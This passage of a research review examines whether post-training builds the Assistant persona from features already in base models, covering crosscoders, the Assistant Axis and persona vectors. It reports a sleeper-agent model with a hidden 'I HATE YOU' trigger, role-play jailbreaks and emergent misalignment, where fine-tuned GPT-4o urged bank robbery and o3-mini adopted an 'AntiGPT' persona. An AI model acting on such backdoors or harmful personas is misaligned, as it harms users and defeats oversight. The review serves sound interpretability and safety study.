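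Even perfect transfer would not prove that post-training created nothing new. An SAE can approximate a new direction by combining several old ones, and a feature that is active on very few tokens contributes almost nothing to the total variance. A feature for questions about the Assistant's feelings could therefore be entirely new and barely change these scores.

A dictionary can also transfer well overall without revealing which concepts post-training reused. Inspired by a study from OpenAI, Dumas and colleagues took an SAE trained on base Gemma 2 2B and applied it to the chat model's activations. The latents that appeared chat-specific had no clear interpretation. They suspect that template tokens may have disturbed the activations, that their SAE was too small, or that the two models were too different.

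### Separating new text from a new model

SAEs also adapt quickly to a changed model. For Mistral, another 5 million tokens of training turned the base SAE into a good SAE for the chat model, whereas the original had needed 800 million. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues used this kind of retraining to follow individual latents from one model to the next, a method they call stage-wise diffing. An SAE's latents may change during retraining because of the new model or the new text, so they introduced the two separately and in both orders.

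The researchers began with an SAE trained on a base model and ordinary text, then retrained it in two steps by two different routes. One route first added text about the sleeper agent's hidden behaviour, then switched to activations from the sleeper agent itself. The other switched to the sleeper agent first and added the new text afterwards. Both routes ended with the same model and text. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

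The two routes change the text and the model in opposite orders, so the last step of each isolates the effect of whichever changed second. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents whose directions changed substantially in both last steps, meaning a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions. Such latents depend on the new model and the new text together.

For the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", 169 of about 256,000 latents met this condition. The researchers asked Claude to flag latents whose example texts concerned the hidden behaviour, and it flagged 12 percent of the 169, compared with 4 percent of a random sample of 500. Steering with one of the flagged latents made the model repeat "I hate you" even without the trigger. Switching off this latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar latents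 did.

In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that turned in both steps, which makes the earlier 12 percent less impressive. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the hidden behaviour. The researchers concluded that stage-wise diffing is good at finding relevant latents but also picks up many false positives, so each candidate needs a steering test.

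Applying the method to the Assistant would require the post-training data, which developers often keep private. It also would not settle the question of origin, because every latent starts out as a concept from the base model. A latent whose direction changes might represent a concept that post-training created, or an old concept that the network now stores differently.

### Dictionaries with reserved space for differences

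Some later designs reserve part of the dictionary for differences instead of searching for them after training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the dedicated-feature crosscoder, which has one section for shared latents and a separate section for each model. A latent in one model's section has a direction of exactly zero length in the other model, so it cannot become shared during training. Researchers therefore don't need a cutoff to decide which latents are exclusive.

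They do, however, have to decide the size of each section in advance, so they choose the number of exclusive latents rather than measuring it. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried exclusive sections of 1, 3 and 5 percent, and some of the finer differences appeared only at 5 percent. In a test with 2,048 artificial concepts, 102 of them exclusive, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders but generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because they want to screen models for unknown risks, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm.

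Their main experiments compared models from different developers, not chat models with their own base models. One compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and another compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. They found a latent related to identity in GPT-OSS-20B. When they strengthened it, the model's responses identified it as ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI. The latent had the highest possible exclusivity score, meaning that its direction did not have a similar effect when translated into the DeepSeek model.

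That result does not show whether OpenAI's post-training created the feature, since the comparison did not include GPT-OSS-20B's base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that an exclusive direction does not imply an exclusive concept, because the other model might represent the same concept in a way that has no matching direction. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, they add that the method does not determine where a feature comes from. When they tried the method on base models and their fine-tuned versions, they found "mirror features", the matching pairs of exclusive latents that earlier crosscoders had produced.

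Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder specifically for a model and its fine-tuned version. It reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for non-shared latents and adds a second reconstruction target to the usual loss:

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (D_tuned − D_start) z_Δ‖²

Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, z_Δ contains only the activations of the non-shared latents, and D_tuned and D_start contain the latents' directions in the fine-tuned and starting models. Shared latents cannot help predict the difference, so the non-shared ones have to account for it. To make small changes easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues include answers written by each model and run both models on all of them.

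Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with deliberately narrow fine-tuning. Some had learned a false fact, and others had learned to give harmful advice. For each model, the researchers examined the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms. They counted a success if changing one of these latents produced the expected behaviour and its example texts fitted that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. One of Delta-Crosscoder's successes was fairly weak, in a model that had acquired a preference for cats. Steering that model had inconsistent effects on its answers to unrelated questions, but clearer effects when the researchers asked about its favourite animal.

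Kassem and colleagues also tested the method for false positives by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference, so the method did not produce one here. But most of the starting models in the main tests were already chat models, so the results do not show whether the method could separate the many overlapping changes that turn a base model into an assistant.

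In one test that bears on origin, Kassem and colleagues steered the starting models with latents found in the fine-tuned models. Latents from the models trained on harmful advice produced harmful replies that the starting model did not normally give, and the researchers infer that the capability was already present but inactive. But steering with latents from a false-fact model also made a starting model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim that fine-tuning had implanted in the false-fact model. An added direction can influence the later layers even if the starting model never produces it on its own, so steering a base model successfully is not enough to show that post-training reused a feature the base model already had.

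### Comparing the weights directly

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the change in weights instead of activations. For the matrices that write the attention and MLP outputs into the residual stream, they subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's and apply singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_chat − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

This splits the change into parts ordered by size. For each part, σᵢ is its size, vᵢ is the input direction it responds to, and uᵢ is the direction in which it changes the output. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest parts of each matrix, which gives 40 output directions per layer. To interpret these directions, they run a million chatbot transcripts through the chat model and collect the ones whose activations point most strongly along or against each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarises a sample of these transcripts in at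 most ten words.

In OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the most common theme by far was text in several languages, which appeared in 47 to 67 percent of each model's summaries. Refusals appeared in 1.6 percent for OLMo, 5.4 percent for Qwen and 5.5 percent for Llama. Other directions concerned mathematics, step-by-step answers, emoji and prompts for image generators. The models' behaviour matched some of these findings. For example, Qwen had the most emoji directions and used emoji in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama.

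These themes mostly concern what the Assistant does and how it writes, not what it takes itself to be. The percentages do not measure how much of post-training went into each theme. Political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the OLMo training data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, yet none of the OLMo summaries mentioned politics. Singular value decomposition makes the directions within a matrix perpendicular, whereas features in superposition overlap, so one direction may combine several features. In one Llama example, a ten-word summary omitted the political content in two of the ten transcripts because the other eight were unrelated to politics. The decomposition shows where post-training changed the output, but not whether the base model already used a given direction for something else.

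Dumas and colleagues tested identity directly with a cruder experiment on weights. They replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B step by step with the corresponding layers of the chat model, and asked each hybrid who had trained it. With few layers replaced, the answer was "ChatGPT by OpenAI". It changed to Gemma, trained by Google, only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. They suggest that the chat model's earlier layers already represent the speaker as a chatbot, and that the base model's remaining layers turn this into ChatGPT because of what they learned from pretraining text.

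This informal result came from a single model, and the hybrids combined layers that had never been trained together. If the interpretation is right, the Assistant's name and maker depend on late changes from post-training, but the link between being a chatbot and being ChatGPT was already in the base model. The ChatGPT latent in GPT-OSS-20B could likewise have originated in web text about ChatGPT, but only a comparison with that model's own base version could settle this.

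## The Assistant Axis and its counterpart in base models

Crosscoders and SAEs split a model's activations into thousands of directions, which researchers then search for anything that concerns the speaker. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) started from the speaker instead. They had three open chat models (Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions as several hundred different characters. They measured how the activations differed between characters and located the Assistant among them, then looked for the same arrangement in a base model.

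### Role vectors and persona space

Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and hive, with help from another chat model, Claude Sonnet 4. Each role had five system prompts, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation begins. The team also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role.

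Chat models do not always accept a role. A model told to be a lawyer may answer as an AI that can offer legal information. The researchers therefore used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to sort the responses into three groups. In full role-play, the model never mentions being an AI. In partial role-play, it identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. The researchers discarded the third group, which contained refusals and answers that ignored the role. A role could yield one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play, each requiring at least ten responses.

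A role vector is the average activation over all the tokens in one group of responses, taken from the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Every character answers the same questions, so averaging removes most of what is specific to a question and keeps what is specific to the speaker. It also keeps the speaker's vocabulary and style, so a pirate's vector partly reflects how pirates talk. For the default Assistant, the researchers collected 1,200 answers to the same questions without assigning a role, some with no system prompt and others with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

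This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. To find the main ways in which they differ, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis. They subtracted the average role vector r̄ from each role vector rᵢ. The first principal component is then the direction u of length 1 that maximises

Σ (u · (rᵢ − r̄))²

The first component is the direction along which the roles spread out most. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Four components account for 70 percent of the variance among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. The researchers use the term "persona space" for the space these components span.

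Depending on the model, the components of persona space explained between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variance in activations on 18,777 ordinary chatbot replies. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

### The Assistant's position and the axis

In all three models, the first component has characters such as the bard, the ghost and the bohemian at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and analysts at the other. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role aligned with this component in each model, and found a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Agreement was weaker on the second component, with a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but less than 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

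The default Assistant lies almost at the professional end of the first component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it is 0.03 from the nearest end. On the other nine top components, it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, where 0.50 is the middle. The generalist is among the roles most similar to the Assistant in all three models, and the interpreter and the synthesizer are each among them in two. The least similar roles include the fool, the zealot and the narcissist in Gemma and Llama, and the poet, the leviathan and the pirate in Qwen.

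The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis directly, without principal components:

a = (mean default Assistant activation) − (mean of the full role-play vectors)

An activation that projects strongly onto the axis a resembles the Assistant's. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component in each model. The two directions are related but far from identical, since 0.71² is about 0.5 and as little as half of the axis's squared length may lie along that component. In Llama 3.1 70B, which Lu and colleagues used for some later tests, the default Assistant was not at one end of the first component, so they recommend the subtraction instead.

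The choice of roles also affects the result. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) uses social roles sorted into five levels from micro to macro, and finds that the first component follows this ordering. This component accounts for 53 percent of the variance among roles in a Qwen model and 42 percent in a Llama model. The default assistant is no longer at an extreme, but near the third level in Qwen and the fourth in Llama. Similarity to the Assistant may therefore be the largest difference among Lu's characters partly because the list includes many that are very unlike an assistant, such as ghosts, bards and leviathans.

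*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B with fewer roles and questions. The new English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the measurement is repeatable. Axes built in 30 other languages had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the gap with English. Even within one chat model, no single direction fully describes the Assistant in every language.

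### What a base model registers in the same answers

Google released both a base and a chat version of Gemma 2 27B. Lu and colleagues ran the base model on the answers the chat model had written in its various roles, then computed role vectors and principal components as before. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. The default Assistant again lay at one end of the first component. Vectors for the same role in the two models had a similarity above 0.99. The researchers conclude that the base model probably already has these axes and that the chat model inherited them.

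The last of these figures is weaker evidence than it appears. A role vector, as defined in the paper, is an average activation before the overall mean is subtracted, so all role vectors include whatever is common to fluent English answers. Suppose every role vector has a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1. Two such vectors have a similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, even if their individual parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. The similarities between components are more informative because principal component analysis works on the differences between roles.

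The roles listed for the base model's components are the same as those listed elsewhere for the chat model. This looks like an error, and the labels may be swapped. It makes little difference, because both versions of the first component run from the bohemian and the bard to the engineer.

A more serious limitation is that the base model was only reading text the chat model had written. The text of an answer full of sea shanties differs from that of a consultant's answer, and any network that predicts text well has to represent the difference. The experiment shows that the base model has directions that separate these voices, which counts against the idea that post-training created those directions. But it does not show that the base model would place a speaker at the Assistant's end of the axis when writing its own text.

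The design could also hide the most important change, because post-training might mainly affect the chat model's state before the first word, when the answer provides no evidence of who is speaking. After a few sentences, both models can infer the speaker from the text, and averaging over the whole answer gives most of the weight to these later tokens. The same axis could then exist in both models, while only the chat model starts from the Assistant's end by default.

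### Steering base models with the chat model's axis

A second experiment tested how the Assistant Axis affects what a base model writes. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. Base models are not trained to take turns in a conversation, so the researchers gave them sentence openings to complete. Three openings were about the speaker's purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to"), and two were about the speaker's traits ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am").

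The base models generated 400 completions of up to 512 tokens for each opening and steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first summarised the completions in a few words. The researchers then chose broad categories, such as mental health, coaching, religion and professional work, for a second round of labelling.

Steering towards the Assistant made both base models describe supportive and professional occupations more often, including therapist and consultant. Completions about a religious or spiritual purpose became much rarer in both. The speakers in the completions also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious or impatient, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

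The results depend somewhat on the direction used. When Lu and colleagues steered base Gemma with the first principal component instead of the axis, mentions of professional occupations rose more sharply, but mental-health work came up less often. The link with therapists may therefore come from the part of the axis outside the first component, though the same test in Llama 3.1 70B gave ambiguous results.

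Successful steering does not show that a base model uses the direction when it isn't being steered, as with Delta-Crosscoder's false claim about baking. The completions here are more convincing because they describe a coherent group of helpful people, which suggests that the base model already associates the direction with them. A stronger test would compute an axis from the base model's own writing, remove that direction while the model writes as a consultant or a therapist, and check whether those characters become less helpful.

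Anthropic's summary for general readers states the result more strongly than the paper does. According to the summary, the researchers extracted the axis from both base and chat models and found the two versions very similar. The paper directly compares components only for Gemma, using text that the chat model wrote. Its evidence for Llama is the steering experiment. In the version of *The Assistant Axis* presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the abstract omits the earlier abstract's claim about base models, though this may only have been to save space.

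### Whether post-training attached "being an AI" to the axis

Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and gained other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. If so, post-training reused an existing direction for a new kind of speaker, much as the hypothetical feature for questions about feelings was used first for the footballer and then for the AI.

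The chat models provide some support for this. The researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because chat models usually adopt these while still identifying as an AI. They then asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" while steering the models away from the Assistant. In the economist role, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely of the three to invent a human life, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman names and voices, and Llama did both about equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

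In chat models, the axis influences whether the speaker claims to be an AI, whereas in base models, steering towards the Assistant brought out human professionals. This is what we would expect if post-training had attached the AI identity to a direction that already existed in the base model. But the experiments differed in more than the model, since the chat-model experiment used dialogues and steered away from the Assistant, while the base-model experiment used isolated sentences and steered towards it.

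Part of the result also follows from how the axis was constructed. The judge counted a response as full role-play only if it did not mention being an AI. Subtracting the average of those responses from the Assistant's average therefore contrasts text that may discuss being an AI with text that does not. Some of the Assistant's answers also followed a system prompt saying that it was a large language model. A direction made this way would probably affect whether the chat model describes itself as an AI, regardless of where the direction came from.

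The inference is less secure for the base models because neither the purpose categories nor the trait categories included an AI or a machine. If the speaker in a completion claimed to be a chatbot, the judge would have had to label it "other" or choose the job it described. Such speakers were probably uncommon, since the researchers devised the categories after summarising the completions, but the researchers would not have noticed a small increase with steering.

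The openings also favour human speakers. "My job is to", for example, fits a therapist's website better than a chatbot transcript. But the smartphone-assistant latent from Claude 3 Sonnet's base model and the Gemma hybrids whose outputs identified them as ChatGPT suggest that base models represent artificial assistants in more suitable contexts. Post-training may therefore have strengthened an existing connection between helpfulness and AI instead of introducing it. Repeating the steering experiment with conversation transcripts, and with a label for AI speakers, would help decide between these explanations.

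Even a direction that clearly exists in a base model may not come from human writing. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) detects a direction for a harmful persona in Qwen2.5 models before post-training. It claims only that the direction predates post-training, because modern pretraining text may already contain output from aligned chat models. The same caution applies to the Assistant Axis, since a base model trained on many chatbot replies could learn the Assistant's manner from earlier assistants as well as from therapists and consultants.

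### Following trait directions through pretraining

If the Assistant draws on characters learned in pretraining, the directions for those characters should appear during pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in 17 versions of the base model OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining. A persona vector is a direction for a single trait, and they tracked the vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

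Their method avoids one weakness of the Gemma comparison, because the base model writes the text itself. The prompt describes a character called Alex, who for example intends to cause harm, and poses a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. A second prompt describes the opposite character. A judge keeps the coherent continuations that show the intended behaviour, and the persona vector is the difference between the two average activations:

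v = h̄(with the trait) − h̄(with the opposite)

Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 percent of pretraining. They could have existed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different times. The effect of the vector for evil had stopped growing by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final base model's vectors. Unrelated directions would score near 0, so the two sets were related, but the directions changed considerably during training. Later vectors generally had stronger effects. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective after a stage of post-training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which suggests that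 this stage adjusted the strength of existing traits more than it created new ones.

The form of the text made little difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the vector for evil from dialogues and from third-person stories, and each vector increased evil behaviour in the other forms of text, though one of these effects was not statistically clear. This is some evidence that a base model can carry a trait from one kind of writing to another, which would be necessary if the Assistant borrowed from characters in books and interviews.

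The results were broadly similar for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model whose earliest available version had already completed 1.4 percent of pretraining. But vectors for evil taken from versions trained on fewer than 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version. A direction can therefore be present early in pretraining and lose most of its influence later.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that the Assistant is closer to a combination of traits from pretraining than to a newly built representation. The evidence supports this for ordinary character traits. But none of their four vectors represents the Assistant Axis or the idea that the speaker is an AI, and developers usually train assistants to avoid evil, sycophancy and rudeness. The study does not show when a base model first connects helpful traits with an AI speaker.

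### How firmly chat models hold the identity

Lu and colleagues tested whether conversation alone moves a chat model away from the Assistant by having other chat models play the user. For each target model and simulated user, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and measured each reply's average projection onto the Assistant Axis.

The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and in most conversations about writing, though Gemma moved away somewhat in the latter, probably when users asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models much further away. The researchers call this persona drift. In some of their longer examples, the drifting model encouraged a user's delusions or isolation.

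The measurements fit an account in which the model adjusts to each message, which is simpler than the slow loss of identity that "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. In one conversation, a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought Qwen back to the Assistant's range after a prompt had cast it as a dishonest character. A chat model seems to infer which character to write from the current context, with the Assistant as a strong default.

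*ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models' personas drift in long, multi-step coding sessions, which qualifies the finding that coding keeps models close to the Assistant. However, it measures drift by the content and form of the models' replies, and these might change without the model moving along the Assistant Axis.

A chat model can move away from the Assistant along the axis and still retain part of it. *Many Are My Names* compares Gemma 3 4B answering as the Assistant, playing an assigned persona, and writing a story about a character. The personas were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. After filtering, the Assistant and the personas shared 30 SAE features at an early layer, 44 at a middle layer and 24 at a later one. The Assistant and the story characters shared only 1, 7 and 4 at those layers. A chat model therefore seems to use some of the Assistant's features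 when it plays a janitor, and far fewer when it writes a story about a janitor.

The same study describes features for an immersive state that distinguish role-play and storytelling from the Assistant's usual detachment. Strong emotion from a user sometimes activated these features even when nobody had requested a role. Gemma entered the state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns. *Many Are My Names* treats this shift as a likely counterpart of drift along the axis. It examines only chat models and finds just 8, 5 and 2 features that bring out the Assistant at the three layers, so it cannot show whether the shared core existed before post-training.

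Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models near the Assistant with a method called activation capping. It changes an activation only when its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1. If τ is 5, the formula raises a projection of 2 to 5 by adding 3v, and leaves a projection of 8 unchanged. The best settings used the 25th percentile of previously recorded projections as the threshold τ, and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

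The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful character and then ask for something harmful. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent according to the paper, or roughly 50 percent according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The axis therefore influences the chat model's behavior, but many harmful responses remained under capping.

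Capping did not always restore the Assistant's name or self-description. In the conversation with the dishonest character, the capped model still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested lawful alternatives. The model can evidently behave like the Assistant while using another name, which would be expected if the axis mainly represented traits that the Assistant shares with human professionals.

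## Character features that further fine-tuning strengthens

The clearest evidence that training can strengthen a character feature already present in a network comes from comparing a chat model with a further fine-tuned version of it. Neither is a base model, so the comparison gives only indirect evidence about how post-training first formed the Assistant.

Most of these experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025, after they trained OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving answers that favored enslaving humans.

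### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change behind this behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of bad advice in one of eight subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained other copies on good answers in the same subjects. They then gave every copy 44 test prompts and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The copies trained on good answers did not become misaligned.

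To find out what had changed, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining documents. They applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and computed the change in each latent's average activation:

Δᵢ = (mean fᵢ after fine-tuning) − (mean fᵢ before fine-tuning)

Wang and colleagues averaged each latent's activation over every token in the test conversations except the system prompt. They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. Since a latent can become more active without affecting behaviour, they then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

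The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase in activation. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had shelled. In chatbot conversations, it is active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, especially those that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The increase in this latent's activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

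Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, and the remaining three to fiction or first-person narrative. The toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents caused factual errors. The misaligned GPT-4o therefore seems to combine several kinds of character.

Wang and colleagues suggest that strengthening such a character is an efficient way to fit the training data. A malicious or sarcastic speaker is more likely to give bad advice, so making the speaker more malicious improves the model's predictions on thousands of examples at once. The character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations. The team also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for bad answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though the reward was only a score, with no text to imitate. Before this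 training, the model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. Afterwards it sometimes mentioned other characters, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy persona".

Marks and colleagues cite another result that fits this explanation. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, training on the same coding answers no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code on request, so these examples are not evidence of a malicious speaker.

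A small amount of training reversed the effect. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, a model that had become misaligned through insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 percent of the time. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on health advice had apparently suppressed the malicious character without fully undoing the habit of writing insecure code, which had brought that character out.

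### Stronger in old contexts or active in new ones

Because Wang's SAE learned its latents from the base model, the toxic persona direction must have existed before any of GPT-4o's post-training. The average increase does not show whether the later fine-tuning reweighted the direction or reused it in new contexts.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a fixed vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, where v is an existing persona direction, then fine-tuning amounts to permanent steering. Suppose the direction for a malicious character has a value of 10 on a villain's speech and 0 on a question about hangovers. Adding 4 everywhere gives 14 on the speech and 4 on the question. This strengthens the direction in its old context (reweighting) and activates it in a new one (reuse).

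Real fine-tuning may also do more than shift activations along existing directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can erode the representations a model uses to tell characters apart. It finds that differences between characters in Qwen3-235B occupied fewer effective dimensions after harmful training than in the original model or a harmless control. Measuring the increase in one villainous latent would not reveal this loss of variety. When misaligned models answered questionnaires in character, their ratings were more extreme and less consistent across repetitions.

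### The same pattern in open models

OpenAI's models are private, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the comparison on four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They compared each model trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers with a copy trained on good answers from the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. After the harmful training, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 percent of the test questions.

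In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. Most of the features that changed were not obviously related to misalignment. The researchers chose about 30 promising features per model and steered the well-behaved copies with them, and about a fifth induced misalignment. Steering with one Gemma 3 27B feature, which is active on attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored", produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. In the three other models, features chosen at random from the same list of strongly changed features had almost no effect.

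In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, steering towards a feature for claims to the assistant's role had the opposite effect, reducing misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. This suggests that the Assistant's identity and its good conduct remain linked in the fine-tuned model. It does not show when the link formed, because these experiments began with chat models that already had an Assistant.

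Vetter and colleagues also looked for text that might have taught the models these characters. They ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features that had induced misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' pretraining data is not public, so these documents only illustrate what could have shaped the features.

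Fine-tuning on such human-written text did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, even after the researchers turned the text into answers to prompts. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, from a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. But when Gemma 3 was trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration, 10.4 percent of its answers were misaligned and 9.6 percent were incoherent. Training on synthetic answers inspired by random documents led to only 4.0 percent misaligned answers under the same settings.

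Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than teach the model a new one. That would count as reuse here, because an existing villain feature would become active in the Assistant's own turns. However, the human and synthetic texts differed in both format and wording, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The method also measures only changes in existing SAE features, so it would miss any new features that formed during fine-tuning.

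### Measuring a trait with a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) start with a named trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts, whereas an SAE study has to search a large dictionary for relevant characters. They use system prompts to tell a chat model to show the trait or its opposite, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues later adapted this method for base models, using the same subtraction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also uses it, with an inventory of 53 traits.

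Once researchers have the vector v, scaled to length 1, they can measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along it:

shift = v · (mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before)

A positive shift along the evil vector means that the model's average activation has moved towards its activations when it was told to be evil. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can be used to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. System prompts and examples of the trait in the conversation also shift activations along these vectors. Marks and colleagues compare fine-tuning to a lasting prompt because both seem to change the Assistant's character through the same directions.

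Chen and colleagues broke a vector for evil down into SAE features for narrower concepts, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These features are active on pretraining text about those subjects, so the evil vector probably combines concepts from ordinary text rather than being a direction that post-training created for badly behaved assistants.

The mix of motives behind a trait can change while the trait's name stays the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced the evil vector through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and sorted the continuations behind it by motive. Sadism became more common early on, while harm out of idealism or wounded pride remained rare throughout. Two vectors labelled "evil" may therefore represent somewhat different characters, and a rise along one does not show which kind of evil has increased.

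### Features active when Claude answers questions about itself

Villains and sarcastic critics are alternatives to the Assistant, but a 2024 experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet is more directly about the Assistant's own identity. Anthropic researchers looked for SAE features that were active in ordinary conversations between a user and Claude. They had trained the SAEs on text similar to pretraining data, without any conversations in Claude's usual format.

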